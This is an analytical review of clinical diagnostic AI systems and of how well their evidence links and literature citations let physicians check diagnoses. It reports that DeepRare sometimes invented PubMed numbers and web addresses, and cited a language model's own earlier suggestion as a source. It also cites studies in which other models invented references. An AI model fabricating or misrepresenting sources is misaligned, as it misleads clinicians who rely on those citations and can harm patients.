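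Tree-of-Reasoning resembles entailment trees in form. *DiReCT* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2024) explicitly extended entailment trees to clinical notes, but Peng and colleagues cite neither *DiReCT* nor the work on entailment trees. They attribute their design to evidence-based medicine, the principle that clinicians should base decisions on the best available evidence.

The forerunner by Dalvi and colleagues also had a narrower aim, measuring whether a derivation was correct but not whether it was useful to the reader. Peng and colleagues mainly measured whether the diagnoses were correct.

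### The test on hospital records

The 952 inpatients in the test came from 37 departments of a large public hospital and had 4,823 different diseases among them. For each patient, Peng and colleagues made a list that mixed the true diagnoses with random diseases from the same department. The systems had to select the true diagnoses from this list, which a physician on a ward would not have.

Three measures summarize the results. Precision is the share of selected diagnoses that are correct. Recall is the share of the true diagnoses that the system selected. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only when both are high.

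GPT-4o selected three diagnoses for the woman with breast cancer, and two of them were among her six true diagnoses. Its precision was 2/3 (67%), its recall was 2/6 (33%) and its F1 was 44%. MMA, an earlier multi-agent system from largely the same research group, selected five diagnoses, all of them correct, which gave it a precision of 100%, a recall of 83% and an F1 of 91%.

The table shows the results for all patients, in percent. Every method in it uses DeepSeek-V3. Chain-of-thought prompting has a model write out intermediate steps before it answers.

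| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 89.01 | 31.59 | 46.63 |
| Tree of Thoughts | 79.23 | 28.13 | 41.52 |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | 90.32 | 34.04 | 49.45 |
| MMA | 94.23 | 35.68 | 51.76 |
| Tree-of-Reasoning | 95.70 | 46.60 | 62.68 |
| Tree-of-Reasoning without the evidence tree | 84.87 | 36.52 | 51.07 |
| Tree-of-Reasoning without cross-verification | 90.33 | 41.84 | 57.19 |
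| Tree-of-Reasoning without retrieval | 93.07 | 44.21 | 59.94 |

Tree-of-Reasoning beat MMA, the next-best system, by almost 11 F1 points, and nearly all of that gain came from higher recall. It still missed more than half of the true diagnoses, even though all of them were on the list. A clinician who checked every branch of the tree would not discover these omissions.

The high precision is not very impressive because the wrong options were easy to reject. Peng and colleagues print only one complete case, the man with hoarseness. Seven of the eleven options on his list were correct. The other four were enlarged veins in the stomach, an ulcer at the scar stage, anemia and a small pneumothorax (a leak of air around the lung), all of which are hard to confuse with cancer of the larynx. The test mostly measures whether a system can match a list of diseases to findings in a long record, rather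 than whether it can tell similar diseases apart.

The proportion of correct options also affects the scores. A program that selected all eleven options for this man without reading his record would have a precision of 64%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 78%. If the other lists have a similar proportion of correct options, a program that did this for every patient would outscore every system in the comparison.

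### What the tree does for the agents

Peng and colleagues ran an ablation, which means removing parts of a system to see how much each one contributes. Without the evidence tree, the agents exchanged ordinary prose, and F1 fell from 62.68% to 51.07%. That is slightly below MMA, so the system's lead over MMA depended on the tree. They report no margins of error, but with 952 patients a drop of this size is unlikely to be chance.

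They attribute the improvement to the tree keeping evidence from changing or getting lost as the agents talk. This is plausible, but a template with a separate branch for each disease may instead help by prompting the agents to list more diseases. The ablation cannot distinguish between these explanations. It shows that a structured format helped the agents reach better answers, but this doesn't show that the format helps a physician judge those answers.

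Dividing the work among agents also helped. Peng and colleagues started with the outpatient agent handling all the data and added the specialists one at a time. F1 rose by 2.7 points with the laboratory agent, a further 11.2 with the radiology agent and another 2.1 with the pathology agent. Imaging reports often mention conditions unrelated to the reason for the scan, such as the hoarse man's kidney stone and liver cyst. An agent that reads only those reports is probably more likely to notice them.

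F1 also varied with the choice of model, from 53.64% with GPT-3.5-Turbo to 62.68% with DeepSeek-V3 among five inexpensive models. All five are now far behind the best models, and a newer model might gain less from the tree structure.

### How doctors rated the explanations

Three doctors scored each system's explanations from 0 to 5 for completeness (whether they included all the key evidence needed for a diagnosis) and relevance (whether they included only information that mattered for the case). Tree-of-Reasoning scored 4.0 for completeness, compared with 3.5 for the next-best systems. It scored 4.43 for relevance, slightly below MMA's 4.47.

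On the completeness scale, a score of 4.0 or more means that any omissions are minor and do not affect the core judgment. That is hard to square with a recall of 46.6%. The doctors may have judged only whether each explanation covered the diagnoses it gave. If so, they could not see what was missing, just as a clinician reading the tree cannot. Peng and colleagues do not say how many explanations the doctors rated or whether they knew which system had written each one.

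Peng and colleagues base their conclusion that real doctors prefer their system on doctors' ratings of explanations. The doctors did not choose a system to work with, and no one measured whether they could find errors or check an answer faster with the tree.

Tree-of-Reasoning lost its advantage in completeness in a later test by much the same group. *Evidence, Logic, and Compliance* (Peng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used hospital data with the same numbers of patients, departments and diseases, but the task was to choose the right department for a patient from four options. Three clinicians scored how completely each system covered the evidence, giving Tree-of-Reasoning 4.3 and MMA 4.47.

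Tree-of-Reasoning's lead in accuracy over chain-of-thought prompting also shrank, from 13 points in the diagnostic test to 2.6 points, with F1 scores of 92.6% and 90.0%. This was partly because choosing a department was easier and left less room for improvement. GPT-5 without any agents reached 89.7%, and the group's new system reached 95.3%.

There seem to be no independent tests of Tree-of-Reasoning. *ClinicalAgents* (2026), which presents another multi-agent system for clinical decisions, cites Tree-of-Reasoning but does not compare its own system with it.

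### Sources that do not reach the reader

With some designs, the reader does not have to search the record for each finding. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) describes a diagnostic system in which each citation gives the number of an item in the record and a passage copied from it. A program checks that the passage appears in that item word for word. If the check fails, the system gets one chance to correct the citation. The check confirms that the quoted words are in the record, but not that they justify the diagnosis.

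F1 fell by 2.7 points without the retrieved medical literature, so some diagnoses depended on it. Because the tree leaves this literature out, readers could not tell from the tree if a passage came from an outdated textbook.

The general rule that connects a finding to a disease can also go unstated. *MedLA* (2025) requires the tree to include it. Each step has a major premise (the general rule), a minor premise (the fact about the patient), and a conclusion. In this format, the diabetes branch would have to state what glucose level indicates diabetes and under what conditions. A physician could then see that a single raised value might not be enough.

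### A place for contrary evidence

The agents in Tree-of-Reasoning tell one another where they disagree, and some of those comments presumably contain evidence against a diagnosis. But the final tree has no line for such evidence, so a reader sees the conclusion of the discussion without the objections.

Several newer diagnostic systems account for evidence against a diagnosis, much as some formal schemes for setting out an argument include a place for rebuttal. Peng and colleagues' 2026 system replaces the tree with a graph in which agents can mark a finding as conflicting with a diagnosis. *MedEinst* (2026) scores each candidate diagnosis by adding points for matching findings and subtracting them for conflicting ones. *Evidence-Grounded Iterative Reasoning for the Diagnosis of Diffuse Cystic Lung Diseases* (2026) links each candidate to both supporting and refuting records, and each imaging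 finding to the CT slice it came from.

These features help only if the system detects that a finding counts against its diagnosis. Peng and colleagues describe a patient with cough and fever whose pathology report mentioned cells with a "hobnail appearance", which can be a sign of cancer. Their graph system had a way to record conflicts but did not detect this one. It treated the illness as simple pneumonia and chose the lung department instead of oncology.

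*MedTRACE* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives contrary evidence a larger role. The system reads clinical text, images and signals such as electrocardiograms. It lists likely diagnoses and estimates whether the evidence is sufficient. If not, it can examine part of an image, search the literature and similar cases, or extract findings from the text. It then labels each new item as supporting a diagnosis, contradicting it or being insufficient to tell.

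The system uses the labels to update the probability of each diagnosis. For each one, it totals the support, S, and the contradiction, C, separately, giving more weight to reliable items. It multiplies the diagnosis's current probability by e raised to the power η(S − C), where η controls how strongly new evidence counts, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose pneumonia starts at 60% and heart failure at 40%, and η is 1. If S − C is −1 for pneumonia and +1 for heart failure, the probabilities become about 17% and 83%.

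In one Tree-of-Reasoning example, a patient's chest X-ray had cloudy areas that initially suggested pneumonia. The system rated the evidence as insufficient and looked further. It found an enlarged heart and a raised level of BNP, a hormone that increases in heart failure. It also found a normal white blood cell count and no fever, which both count against pneumonia. The probability of heart failure rose from 39% to 89%.

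However, the evidence list that accompanies the final diagnosis contains only reliable supporting items. Contradictions appear in a separate log of the system's steps, which a clinician would have to open. The system also refers a case for human review if the contradictory evidence is strong, if its confidence is low or if it runs out of steps. The clinician may therefore get a warning about conflicting evidence but not find that evidence in the list.

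MedTRACE was correct in 81.7% of cases across three kinds of diagnostic task, compared with 77.5% for the best competing system. Its accuracy fell to 78.2% without the step that labels evidence as supporting or contradicting. Like the ablation of Tree-of-Reasoning, this drop is evidence that the structure helps the system.

MedTRACE was wrong in 18.3% of cases but referred only 12.6% for review, so at least 5.7% of cases were wrong with no warning. Lu and colleagues also report an 8.3% rate of wrong diagnoses whose evidence did not match what experts had marked as relevant. If this is a share of all cases, MedTRACE gave the wrong diagnosis in another 10% despite citing evidence that did match. A clinician who checked only whether the evidence was genuine and relevant would probably accept those answers. Lu and colleagues did not test whether clinicians could catch these errors.

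## Links from a diagnosis to the patient's record

A physician using Tree-of-Reasoning must search the record for each finding, whereas an evidence link leads straight to the passage. Some hospital software already provides such links, though not for diagnosis. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes Scout, a system at Duke University's hospitals that answers questions about one patient's record. Each claim in an answer has a citation that links to the source note or test result. Duke made Scout available to 8,306 clinician accounts in July 2026.

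Yeh and colleagues also summarize an earlier randomized trial in seven specialties, in which Scout cut task time by 37.6%. A manual review of 187 of Scout's claims found no invented content, but with a sample of this size the true rate of invention could still be as high as about 1.6%.

### Three ways to make a link

One method is to have the model copy a passage that software can check word for word against the source, though a quotation can pass this check without supporting the whole claim. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested fourteen models on questions about clinical guidelines, and most of them attached exact quotations to over 90% of their claims. Claude Opus 5 did so for 98.0%, but its quotations fully supported only 37.1% of the claims.

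Most of the other quotations partly supported their claims. When Zhang and colleagues searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the share of fully supported claims rose to 85.1%, so the usual problem was that the model had copied too little. A model could also copy too little from a patient's record. If a tree includes the claim that a patient has had a fever for three weeks, but the quotation is only the word "fever", the reader still has to look for the duration in the record.

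Other systems write the text first and look for its sources afterwards. In *Traceable Text*, Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) used GPT-4 to summarize a medical note, split the summary into small claims, and match each claim to a passage in the note. Medical experts reviewed 159 of these links and found that 129 were completely correct, 18 were slightly off in meaning and 12 were wrong. One of the 18 connected "sore throat and cough" to a diagnosis of rhinopharyngitis, an inflammation of the nose and throat that often, but not always, causes those symptoms.

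Matching can also work without a language model reading the two texts together. *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* (Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman, 2026) describes a system that converts each sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then links each summary sentence to the most similar sentence in the note it came from. The system labels a match "verified" if its similarity score is at least 0.70. The researchers chose this cutoff by reviewing examples and did not formally validate it.

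The word "verified" overstates what a high score shows, which is only that two sentences are about similar things. "The scan showed pneumonia" and "the scan showed no pneumonia" are about much the same thing, but they contradict each other. The system also links to only one sentence, even when the summary combines several.

A model can instead mark its sources as it writes. *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) introduced highlighted chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model first repeats the question with numbered tags around the key facts. It then answers, putting the same tags around the phrases that use those facts, and software displays the tags as colored highlights. Nguyen and colleagues found that this made models more accurate on average. When they scrambled the tags in the prompt examples, accuracy fell by about two percentage points but stayed above that of ordinary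 chain-of-thought prompting. The tags can evidently help a model even when its examples link the wrong things, so higher accuracy doesn't show that the links are correct.

### What can go wrong

The table gives invented examples of faults that a reader might find or miss in a tree for a patient with suspected pneumonia.

| Fault | Statement in the tree | What the record contains |
|---|---|---|
| Invented finding | Coughing up blood | No mention of it |
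| Misquotation | Temperature of 39.8 °C | Temperature of 38.9 °C |
| Wrong date | Low oxygen level, given as current | A low level from an admission two years ago |
| Finding that was ruled out | Fluid around the lung | An ultrasound to look for fluid, which found none |
| Omission | Nothing | A new mass in the right lung |

An automatic check for exact wording would catch the first two faults if the tree presented these statements as quotations. It could miss the next two because the words may be in the record. A reader who follows the link can catch those by reading a little further, although the date may be at the top of the note, far from the highlighted sentence. The reader can't find an omission this way because it has no link.

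### The cost of checking a link

A link to a whole document leaves the reader to find the relevant part. Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026) argue in *MAPLE* that a link should lead to the exact phrase the reader needs to see. They built a benchmark from 152 abstracts of melanoma trials. For each abstract, an annotator wrote short summaries of up to 16 aspects, such as the treatment or the side effects, and marked the sentences and phrases behind each summary. The abstracts average 306.5 words and 13.6 sentences, but a summary typically draws on only one or two sentences.

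Their measure of the saving compares the highlighted phrases with the sentences they come from:

reduction in reading = 1 − (length of the highlighted phrases / length of the cited sentences)

If eight words of a 24-word sentence are highlighted, the reduction is 1 − 8/24, or 67%. Average reductions for the eleven models that Chu and colleagues tested ranged from 53% to 71%. They measured the amount of text and did not time readers.

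Models cited 86% to 93% of the sentences that the annotator had marked, but found only 61% to 79% of the phrases. A model can also make its links look easier to check by highlighting too little, so Chu and colleagues advise reading the two results together. In a patient's record, highlighting too little can also mislead the reader. If a model highlights only "fluid around the lung" in a sentence that rules it out, a reader who looks at nothing else will accept the finding.

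Trial abstracts are also much tidier than patient records. ArchEHR-QA, a 2026 competition, sets a similar task using hospital notes. *Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) describes its 167 cases, which contain notes divided into numbered sentences. One task is to find the smallest set of sentences that supports an answer, and another is to match each sentence of a clinician's answer to its sources.

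Checking every statement is slow, even with precise links. The experts who reviewed the summaries and links in Traceable Text typically took 10 to 25 minutes for a summary of about 150 words and a note of about 300. That included proposing corrections, but it is still far longer than it takes to read the note. Links save time mainly by letting a reader check a few statements and leave the rest.

### DiReCT: comparing a model's evidence with physicians'

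A link can lead to a real passage in the record that has little to do with the diagnosis. The DiReCT benchmark, which extends entailment trees to clinical notes, tests whether models pick the passages that physicians would. Wang and colleagues took 511 notes from a public database of hospital records. The notes cover 25 disease categories in five fields of medicine. Each has one main diagnosis, and the researchers removed any text that revealed it.

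Nine physicians annotated the notes, and three senior medical experts checked the annotations. The physicians selected the passages that contributed to the diagnosis, which are called observations. They connected each observation to the diagnosis it supported and wrote a rationale explaining why it mattered. A note has 8.5 observations on average.

DiReCT follows the steps in clinical guidelines, so an observation can be linked to an intermediate diagnosis. In heart failure, symptoms such as breathlessness support only "suspected heart failure". A raised BNP level makes it "strongly suspected", and an abnormal ultrasound of the heart establishes it. The type is then determined by measuring how much of its blood the left side of the heart pumps out with each beat. A model that cites breathlessness as proof of heart failure has therefore linked a real observation to the wrong step.

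DiReCT scores the observations and the explanations separately. Let P be the set of observations that the physicians selected and M the set that the model selected. The completeness of observations is the number in both sets divided by the number in either:

completeness = |P ∩ M| / |P ∪ M|

The faithfulness of explanations looks at the shared observations and counts how many also have a matching rationale and a matching diagnosis. There are two versions, which divide this count by different totals:

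faithfulness among shared observations = matches / |P ∩ M|

faithfulness among all observations = matches / |P ∪ M|

Suppose the physicians selected eight observations in a note on heart failure, the model selected six, and four of these were the same. Together they selected 8 + 6 − 4 = 10 different observations, so completeness is 4/10, or 0.40. If the model's rationale and diagnosis match the physicians' for three of the four shared observations, faithfulness is 3/4, or 0.75, among the shared observations and 3/10, or 0.30, among all ten.

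The model's two additional observations may be real. Completeness falls by the same amount whether the model adds a real symptom that the physicians did not mark or invents one. It therefore measures agreement with the physicians about which evidence matters, and is a poor guide to how often links are false.

"Faithfulness" is a confusing name because DiReCT tests agreement with the physicians' reasoning, not whether the explanation reflects how the model reached its answer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) makes the same distinction, noting that reasoning can be complete and correct without having caused the answer.

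The next table shows 2024 results for the two strongest models in the test. Each model worked with one of three kinds of help: a list of possible diagnoses, the guideline steps that lead to each diagnosis, or those steps plus the criteria for each one.

| Model and help given | Correct diagnosis | Completeness | Faithfulness, shared observations | Faithfulness, all observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
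| GPT-4 Turbo, list | 63.6% | 0.378 | 0.186 | 0.074 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, steps | 61.0% | 0.391 | 0.481 | 0.210 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, steps and criteria | 61.1% | 0.371 | 0.645 | 0.273 |
| Llama 3 70B, list | 50.2% | 0.237 | 0.138 | 0.034 |
| Llama 3 70B, steps | 60.6% | 0.279 | 0.409 | 0.124 |
| Llama 3 70B, steps and criteria | 65.2% | 0.258 | 0.549 | 0.152 |

GPT-4 Turbo was about equally accurate with each kind of help, but its explanations were much closer to the physicians' when it had the guideline steps and criteria. Part of this gain comes from the scoring, since a model given only the list has no information about which intermediate diagnoses the physicians used. Llama 3 70B had the highest accuracy in the table when given the criteria, but its evidence matched the physicians' less often than GPT-4 Turbo's did.

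Wang and colleagues used a small language model to determine which observations and rationales matched. On 100 notes, its agreement with three physicians averaged 0.89 for observations and 0.84 for rationales. That is good enough to rank the models but leaves some error in each score.

Both models are long out of date. *MultiDx* (Deng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer test on 50 of the notes. DeepSeek-R1 recovered 47.3% of the key steps in the physicians' reasoning and ranked the correct diagnosis first in 29.3% of cases. Adding web search and similar past cases raised these figures to 66.5% and 33.3%. These scores are not comparable with the 2024 scores because *MultiDx* used different measures and a small sample. DeepSeek-R1 is also no longer a leading model.

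One patient in DiReCT had a hemorrhagic stroke, which is caused by bleeding in the brain. GPT-4 found the bleed but treated it as a minor clue. It gave more weight to an episode of temporary blindness in one eye, which it took as a criterion for an ischemic stroke, the kind caused by a blocked artery. The physicians who annotated the case counted the blindness only as a reason to suspect a stroke. Links to the record would have confirmed both findings, but a reader would have needed to know what each one implied to see the error.

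Another 73 notes originally lacked a finding needed to establish the diagnosis. Some notes for bacterial pneumonia, for example, had a blank section for the sputum culture. The physicians added one plausible finding to each of these notes, so about a seventh of the benchmark contains some made-up evidence. Wang and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on the original versions. With the guideline steps alone, it still reached the recorded diagnosis in 24 of the 73 cases, sometimes citing evidence as weak as "cough" for bacterial pneumonia. A link to the cough would lead to the correct place in the note, but a cough cannot show that an infection is bacterial.

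### What readers do with the links

Kambhamettu and colleagues tested their links with 21 people, mostly members of a patient and family advisory council. The participants read medical notes beside AI-generated summaries and answered multiple-choice questions about them. Each person had links for half of the questions. Some summaries contained real errors by GPT-4, and the researchers designed the questions so that a reader had to notice where the summary and the note disagreed.

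For these summaries, participants answered 70% of the questions correctly with links and 12.5% without them. They also took less time, averaging 1.8 minutes with links and 2.9 without. One summary, for example, said that the doctor had ordered tests to monitor the patient's blood pressure. The link led to a line in the note recording that the high blood pressure was stable and that the current treatment would continue.

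The percentages represent about 28 and 5 correct answers out of 40, because one participant did not finish and the others each answered two such questions per condition. Even with so few answers, the difference is far too large to be due to chance. Participants were about equally confident with and without links, so those who missed an error generally did not realize it. With summaries that experts had already corrected, 90% of answers were right with links and 75% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

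These conditions favored links because the notes were short, the whole note was on the screen, and the questions pointed readers toward the part of the summary that was wrong. A physician reading a diagnostic tree would have to decide which statements to doubt without such questions as a guide.

Parambath and colleagues observed how 46 medical students, residents and attending physicians decided which statements to check in summaries of two made-up patient charts. Sessions lasted about 30 minutes. Clicking on a sentence in the summary opened the original note at the matching sentence. Participants checked only statements that seemed important or unexpected. This is a sensible use of time, but it would miss an invented finding that fits the expected diagnosis.

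The participants gave the interface an average usability score of 86.25 out of 100, and one said that it saved a lot of time. However, Parambath and colleagues did not measure how long checking took or whether anyone found an error. All three hold shares in the company that makes the interface. The sessions took place between November 2023 and January 2024, but the results did not appear until September 2026.

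Nguyen and colleagues did measure time and accuracy, and their results were less encouraging. They asked 63 students to judge whether a model's answers to arithmetic and reading questions were correct. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong. Each student judged ten answers, with at most two minutes for each. Some students saw all ten with highlights linking the answer to facts in the question, and the rest saw all ten without highlights.

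| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that students judged correctly | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Wrong answers that students judged correctly | 54.8% | 72.2% |
| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |

With highlights, the students accepted 5.7 percentage points more of the right answers and 17.4 points more of the wrong ones. Nguyen and colleagues note that models are usually right in practice, so highlights could still raise the overall share of correct judgments. On these figures, the model would have to be right more than about 75% of the time for that to happen. Even above that level, highlights could do more harm than good in medicine if accepting a wrong diagnosis is worse than questioning a right one.

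The results for wrong answers are the reverse of those from Traceable Text, probably because the errors were different. In Traceable Text, the summary did not match the note, and the link put the two passages side by side. An arithmetic answer can copy every number correctly from the question and then combine them incorrectly. The highlights draw attention to the correct numbers and may make the whole answer look well checked. A wrong diagnosis can misstate the record or reason incorrectly from it, and a link to the record helps mainly with misstatements.

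### Findings that are missing

A physician could confirm every linked finding in the pneumonia and tuberculosis tree and never learn that the record also mentions a mass in the lung. Such omissions are common. In DiReCT, GPT-4 Turbo with the guideline steps found 48% of the observations that the physicians had selected. In *MedCaseReasoning* (Wu et al., 2025), DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 64% of the points in the clinicians' reasoning from published case reports. Some of the missing points may not have affected the diagnosis, but a reader who sees only the model's answer cannot tell which ones did.

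The search settings can cause omissions too. Duke originally let users run Scout over a patient's entire record, but between May and July 2026 it replaced this option with a two-year window. The median cost per task was $1.51 for the whole record and $0.13 for a 30-day window. An answer based on the last two years of records can have a correct citation for every claim and still leave out an operation from five years ago.

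Links from the record back to the diagnosis are a partial remedy. In Traceable Text, a reader can hold down a key to highlight every passage in the note that the summary links to, which makes the unused passages easy to see. A diagnostic tree could also make it easy to see abnormal results that it does not attach to any diagnosis. Highlighting works well for a 300-word note, but in a record of several hundred pages, nearly all of the text would be unused, and the physician would have to search it much as before.

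## Links from a diagnosis to medical literature

A link to the patient's record can confirm that a blood test found a low level of alkaline phosphatase, an enzyme that helps build bone, but it cannot show what the result means. In a patient with severe skeletal problems, a low level points strongly to hypophosphatasia, a rare inherited bone disease. A physician who has never seen a case might have to look that up, and a link to the right article or disease database would save the search.

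*An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepRare, a system that diagnoses rare diseases and links its diagnoses to medical literature. *Nature* published the paper under the same title in February 2026. For each patient, DeepRare lists up to five diseases and writes a few sentences about each, with numbered citations to a list of sources.

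### How DeepRare finds and cites its sources

DeepRare first turns the description of the patient into standard terms. A language model picks out the abnormalities, and software matches each one to the closest entry in the Human Phenotype Ontology, a vocabulary of more than 18,000 terms. If no entry is similar enough, the software drops the finding. Five physicians reviewed the terms for about 370 records and judged DeepRare's version incorrect for 13.1% of them. The errors included inferring sepsis from "autoinflammatory syndrome" and leaving out the word "recurrent" for a child with repeated episodes of low blood sugar. The later searches use these terms, so an error can make them return genuine articles about the wrong problem. The model sees the original description again when it makes its diagnosis, which may limit the effect of such errors.

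The system then searches the web and several medical sources, including PubMed (the main index of biomedical research) and Orphanet and OMIM (reference databases of rare and genetic diseases). By default it takes up to five results from each source. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, summarizes each page in a paragraph and discards pages that are not about medicine. The main model works from these summaries, so if one is wrong, the citation can lead to a real article that does not contain the claim.

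DeepRare also looks for similar patients in a collection of 67,795 earlier cases. Software selects the 50 closest matches and ranks them again with a model trained on medical searches. A language model then judges whether each match is likely to have the same disease as the new patient. Two older diagnostic programs and a language model working without sources also suggest diseases. If the new patient has had genetic testing, the conventional program Exomiser ranks the gene variants.

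All of this goes into a shared memory, which the main model uses to propose five diagnoses. The system looks up each disease by name, and the model judges whether the diagnosis is correct for this patient. If it rejects all five, the system searches more deeply and starts again. Checking each diagnosis this way can remove a bad one, but searching for a disease by name mostly returns descriptions of that disease, and is less likely to find a similar disease that fits the patient better.

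The model writes its final rationale after this step, so the rationale doesn't necessarily describe how it chose the candidates. The model is told to explain in three or four sentences why each disease fits, including which of the patient's findings support it, and to cite as many sources as it can without inventing any. It is not told to include findings against the disease.

Finally, software removes dead links by checking that each web address has a valid form and that the server responds to a request for the page. It does not check the page's content, so a working link to an irrelevant article passes. It may also remove links to genuine articles, because some websites block automated requests.

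### What DeepRare counts as a source

One of the cases that Zhao and colleagues print is a newborn who died with high levels of ammonia in the blood and swelling of the brain. The correct diagnosis was CPS1 deficiency, an inherited disorder in which the body cannot dispose of ammonia. DeepRare's first choice was OTC deficiency, a closely related disorder. Its reference list has eleven entries:

- two medical publications, with web addresses
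- four similar cases
- two suggestions from one of the older diagnostic programs
- three suggestions from a language model

The last group is circular because DeepRare cited a language model's earlier suggestion of OTC deficiency as a source for the same diagnosis. One of the similar cases cited for OTC deficiency was a patient with propionic acidemia, a different disease. The citation numbers in the text also go up to 15, although the list stops at 11, and several of the lower numbers lead to an entry about the wrong disease. The dead-link check cannot detect any of these faults because it only tests web addresses.

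The similar cases in the examples have no web addresses, so a reader cannot look them up, even though they sometimes contribute most to the diagnosis. On one set of 40 published cases, GPT-4o ranked the correct disease first in 2.5% of cases alone and in 62.5% when it could search the case collection. The benefit was smaller for a group of hospital patients whose diseases were not in the collection. For these patients, DeepSeek-V3, the system's usual main model, was correct 26.1% of the time alone and 30.7% with the case search. The complete system reached 37.3%.

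### How accurate are the diagnoses?

Using only descriptions of symptoms and other abnormalities, DeepRare ranked the correct disease first in 57.2% of cases on average across seven public datasets. The next-best system, a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 33.4%. These averages give a dataset of 40 cases the same weight as one of 2,283. If every case counted equally, the figures would be about 44% and 28%. DeepRare's lowest score was 29.2%, on records from a Boston hospital.

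With genetic data from 168 patients at a Shanghai hospital, DeepRare was correct in 69.1% of cases, compared with 55.9% for Exomiser alone. On 163 cases from the same hospital, it scored 64.4%, compared with 54.6% for five experienced rare-disease physicians. The physicians could use search engines but had only the list of standard terms. In a clinic, they would also examine the patient.

The language models in these tests are all out of date now, but the results still show that DeepRare's first-choice diagnosis is often wrong. It is therefore important to know whether its references would help a reader notice the error.

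### What the 95.4% figure measures

Ten specialists in rare diseases reviewed DeepRare's references in 180 randomly chosen cases, with three specialists for each case. They saw the patient's information, the system's diagnoses and the reference list, and judged whether each reference was reliable and directly relevant to the final diagnosis. Each case's score was the average of its three reviews. The average across cases was 95.4%, and at least half of the cases had a perfect score. The abstract reports that expert review "achieved 95.4% agreement" on the system's reasoning chains and presents this as confirmation that they are valid and traceable, although the specialists judged only the references.

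This is a good result for the references, but the specialists did not rate the individual reasoning steps. A reference can be relevant to a disease without supporting the sentence that cites it, and even a true sentence may not show that the patient has the disease.

A reference can also count as relevant when the diagnosis is wrong. DeepRare usually lists five diseases, most of which the patient does not have. If the specialists had rejected every reference about a wrong disease, the score would have been far below 95.4%, so they must have accepted many of these references. They were not entirely consistent, though. One of the two main types of error that Zhao and colleagues describe is a source unrelated to the true disease, which the system cited because its diagnosis was wrong.

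The other type is an invented web address. The system sometimes had no link for a source and made up a plausible one, which led to the wrong page. Either these outputs had not been through the dead-link check, or the invented addresses happened to exist.

Zhao and colleagues also write that the references significantly reduce the time clinicians need to make a decision, and that expert assessment validated this. But the assessment did not measure time or include a comparison group without references, and no one tested whether the references helped physicians recognize a wrong diagnosis.

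### Invented references

A language model can write a convincing citation for an article that does not exist. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* tested this with 70 recommendations from orthopedic guidelines. Of the 2,736 references the model gave, 7.1% were invented and only 49.3% were correct in every detail. The most common error, found in 37.3% of references, was a wrong PubMed identification number, which leads the reader to a different article or to none.

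The share of references that are invented varies greatly between systems. *Trust, truth and transparency* compared nine AI models on surgical information. Five of them, including ChatGPT-5 in its "Think" mode, gave no invented references, while 34% of Grok 3's references were invented. Some invented references had web addresses that appeared to belong to well-known institutions such as the Mayo Clinic. In *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches*, every chat tool except OpenEvidence, a product made for medicine, returned some invented citations.

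Retrieval should reduce the problem because the system can copy the details of a page it has fetched. DeepRare instructs the model to include only sources from the material it received, but this did not always work. In one failed case, a patient with hypophosphatasia had low alkaline phosphatase, osteoporosis and deformed vertebrae, among other findings. DeepRare's first choice was Sjögren syndrome, an autoimmune disease that mainly affects the tear and salivary glands.

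The four references had the PubMed numbers 12345678, 23456789, 34567890 and 1234567. These numbers belong to a declaration on population policy, two papers on head and neck cancer, and a study of the psychological effects of castration and estrogen treatment. The model probably made up numbers that happened to match real articles. A PubMed link with any of them would pass the dead-link check, but a physician who opened it would see within seconds that the article had nothing to do with the patient.

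### Why most failures would survive a check of the links

Anyone who discovered those references would have had good reason to distrust the answer, but would not have learned what was wrong with the diagnosis. Zhao and colleagues attribute the error to DeepRare giving more weight to the patient's antinuclear antibodies than to the low alkaline phosphatase, which was much more specific. Antinuclear antibodies are common in autoimmune diseases but also occur in many other people.

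Three specialists classified 200 randomly chosen failures, which were cases where DeepRare's top five diagnoses did not include the correct disease. The last column of the table is an interpretation of what a reader would typically find if the cited source were genuine.

| Main fault | Cases | What the cited source would contain |
|---|---|---|
| Giving findings the wrong weight | 82 (41%) | Accurate information about a disease that is not the best fit |
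| Confusing the disease with one that looks very similar | 77 (38.5%) | An accurate description of a disease with much the same features |
| Choosing a related but distinct disease | 31 (15.5%) | An accurate description of the related disease |
| Factual error in the reasoning | 5 (2.5%) | Possibly something that contradicts the reasoning |
| Error in linking the evidence | 5 (2.5%) | Information that does not bear on the claim |

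A reader who only checked that each source existed and matched its claim would probably catch some of the ten cases in the last two rows and miss most of the other 190.

However, the 2.5% for linking errors counts only the failures in which the specialists considered linking the main fault, because each case went into a single category. The hypophosphatasia case is an example of a weighing error, even though all four of its references were useless. Other failures outside the 2.5% may also have had bad references.

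Some confusions were unavoidable with the information available. One patient had a disorder caused by changes in the CTCF gene, and DeepRare ranked Cornelia de Lange syndrome first. Both can cause a small head, eyebrows that meet in the middle and delayed development. Zhao and colleagues call this the most clinically astute answer possible from the patient's features, since only a genetic test could identify the correct disease. A perfect reference for Cornelia de Lange syndrome would have made the wrong diagnosis look stronger.

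Literature can help in such cases if it explains how to tell two diseases apart. For the newborn with CPS1 deficiency, the patient's information did not include a urine test for orotic acid, which often distinguishes that disease from OTC deficiency. An article comparing the two diseases would have shown the reader which test was missing. DeepRare instead cited a paper on temporarily high ammonia in newborns and a general chapter on infants with poor muscle tone.

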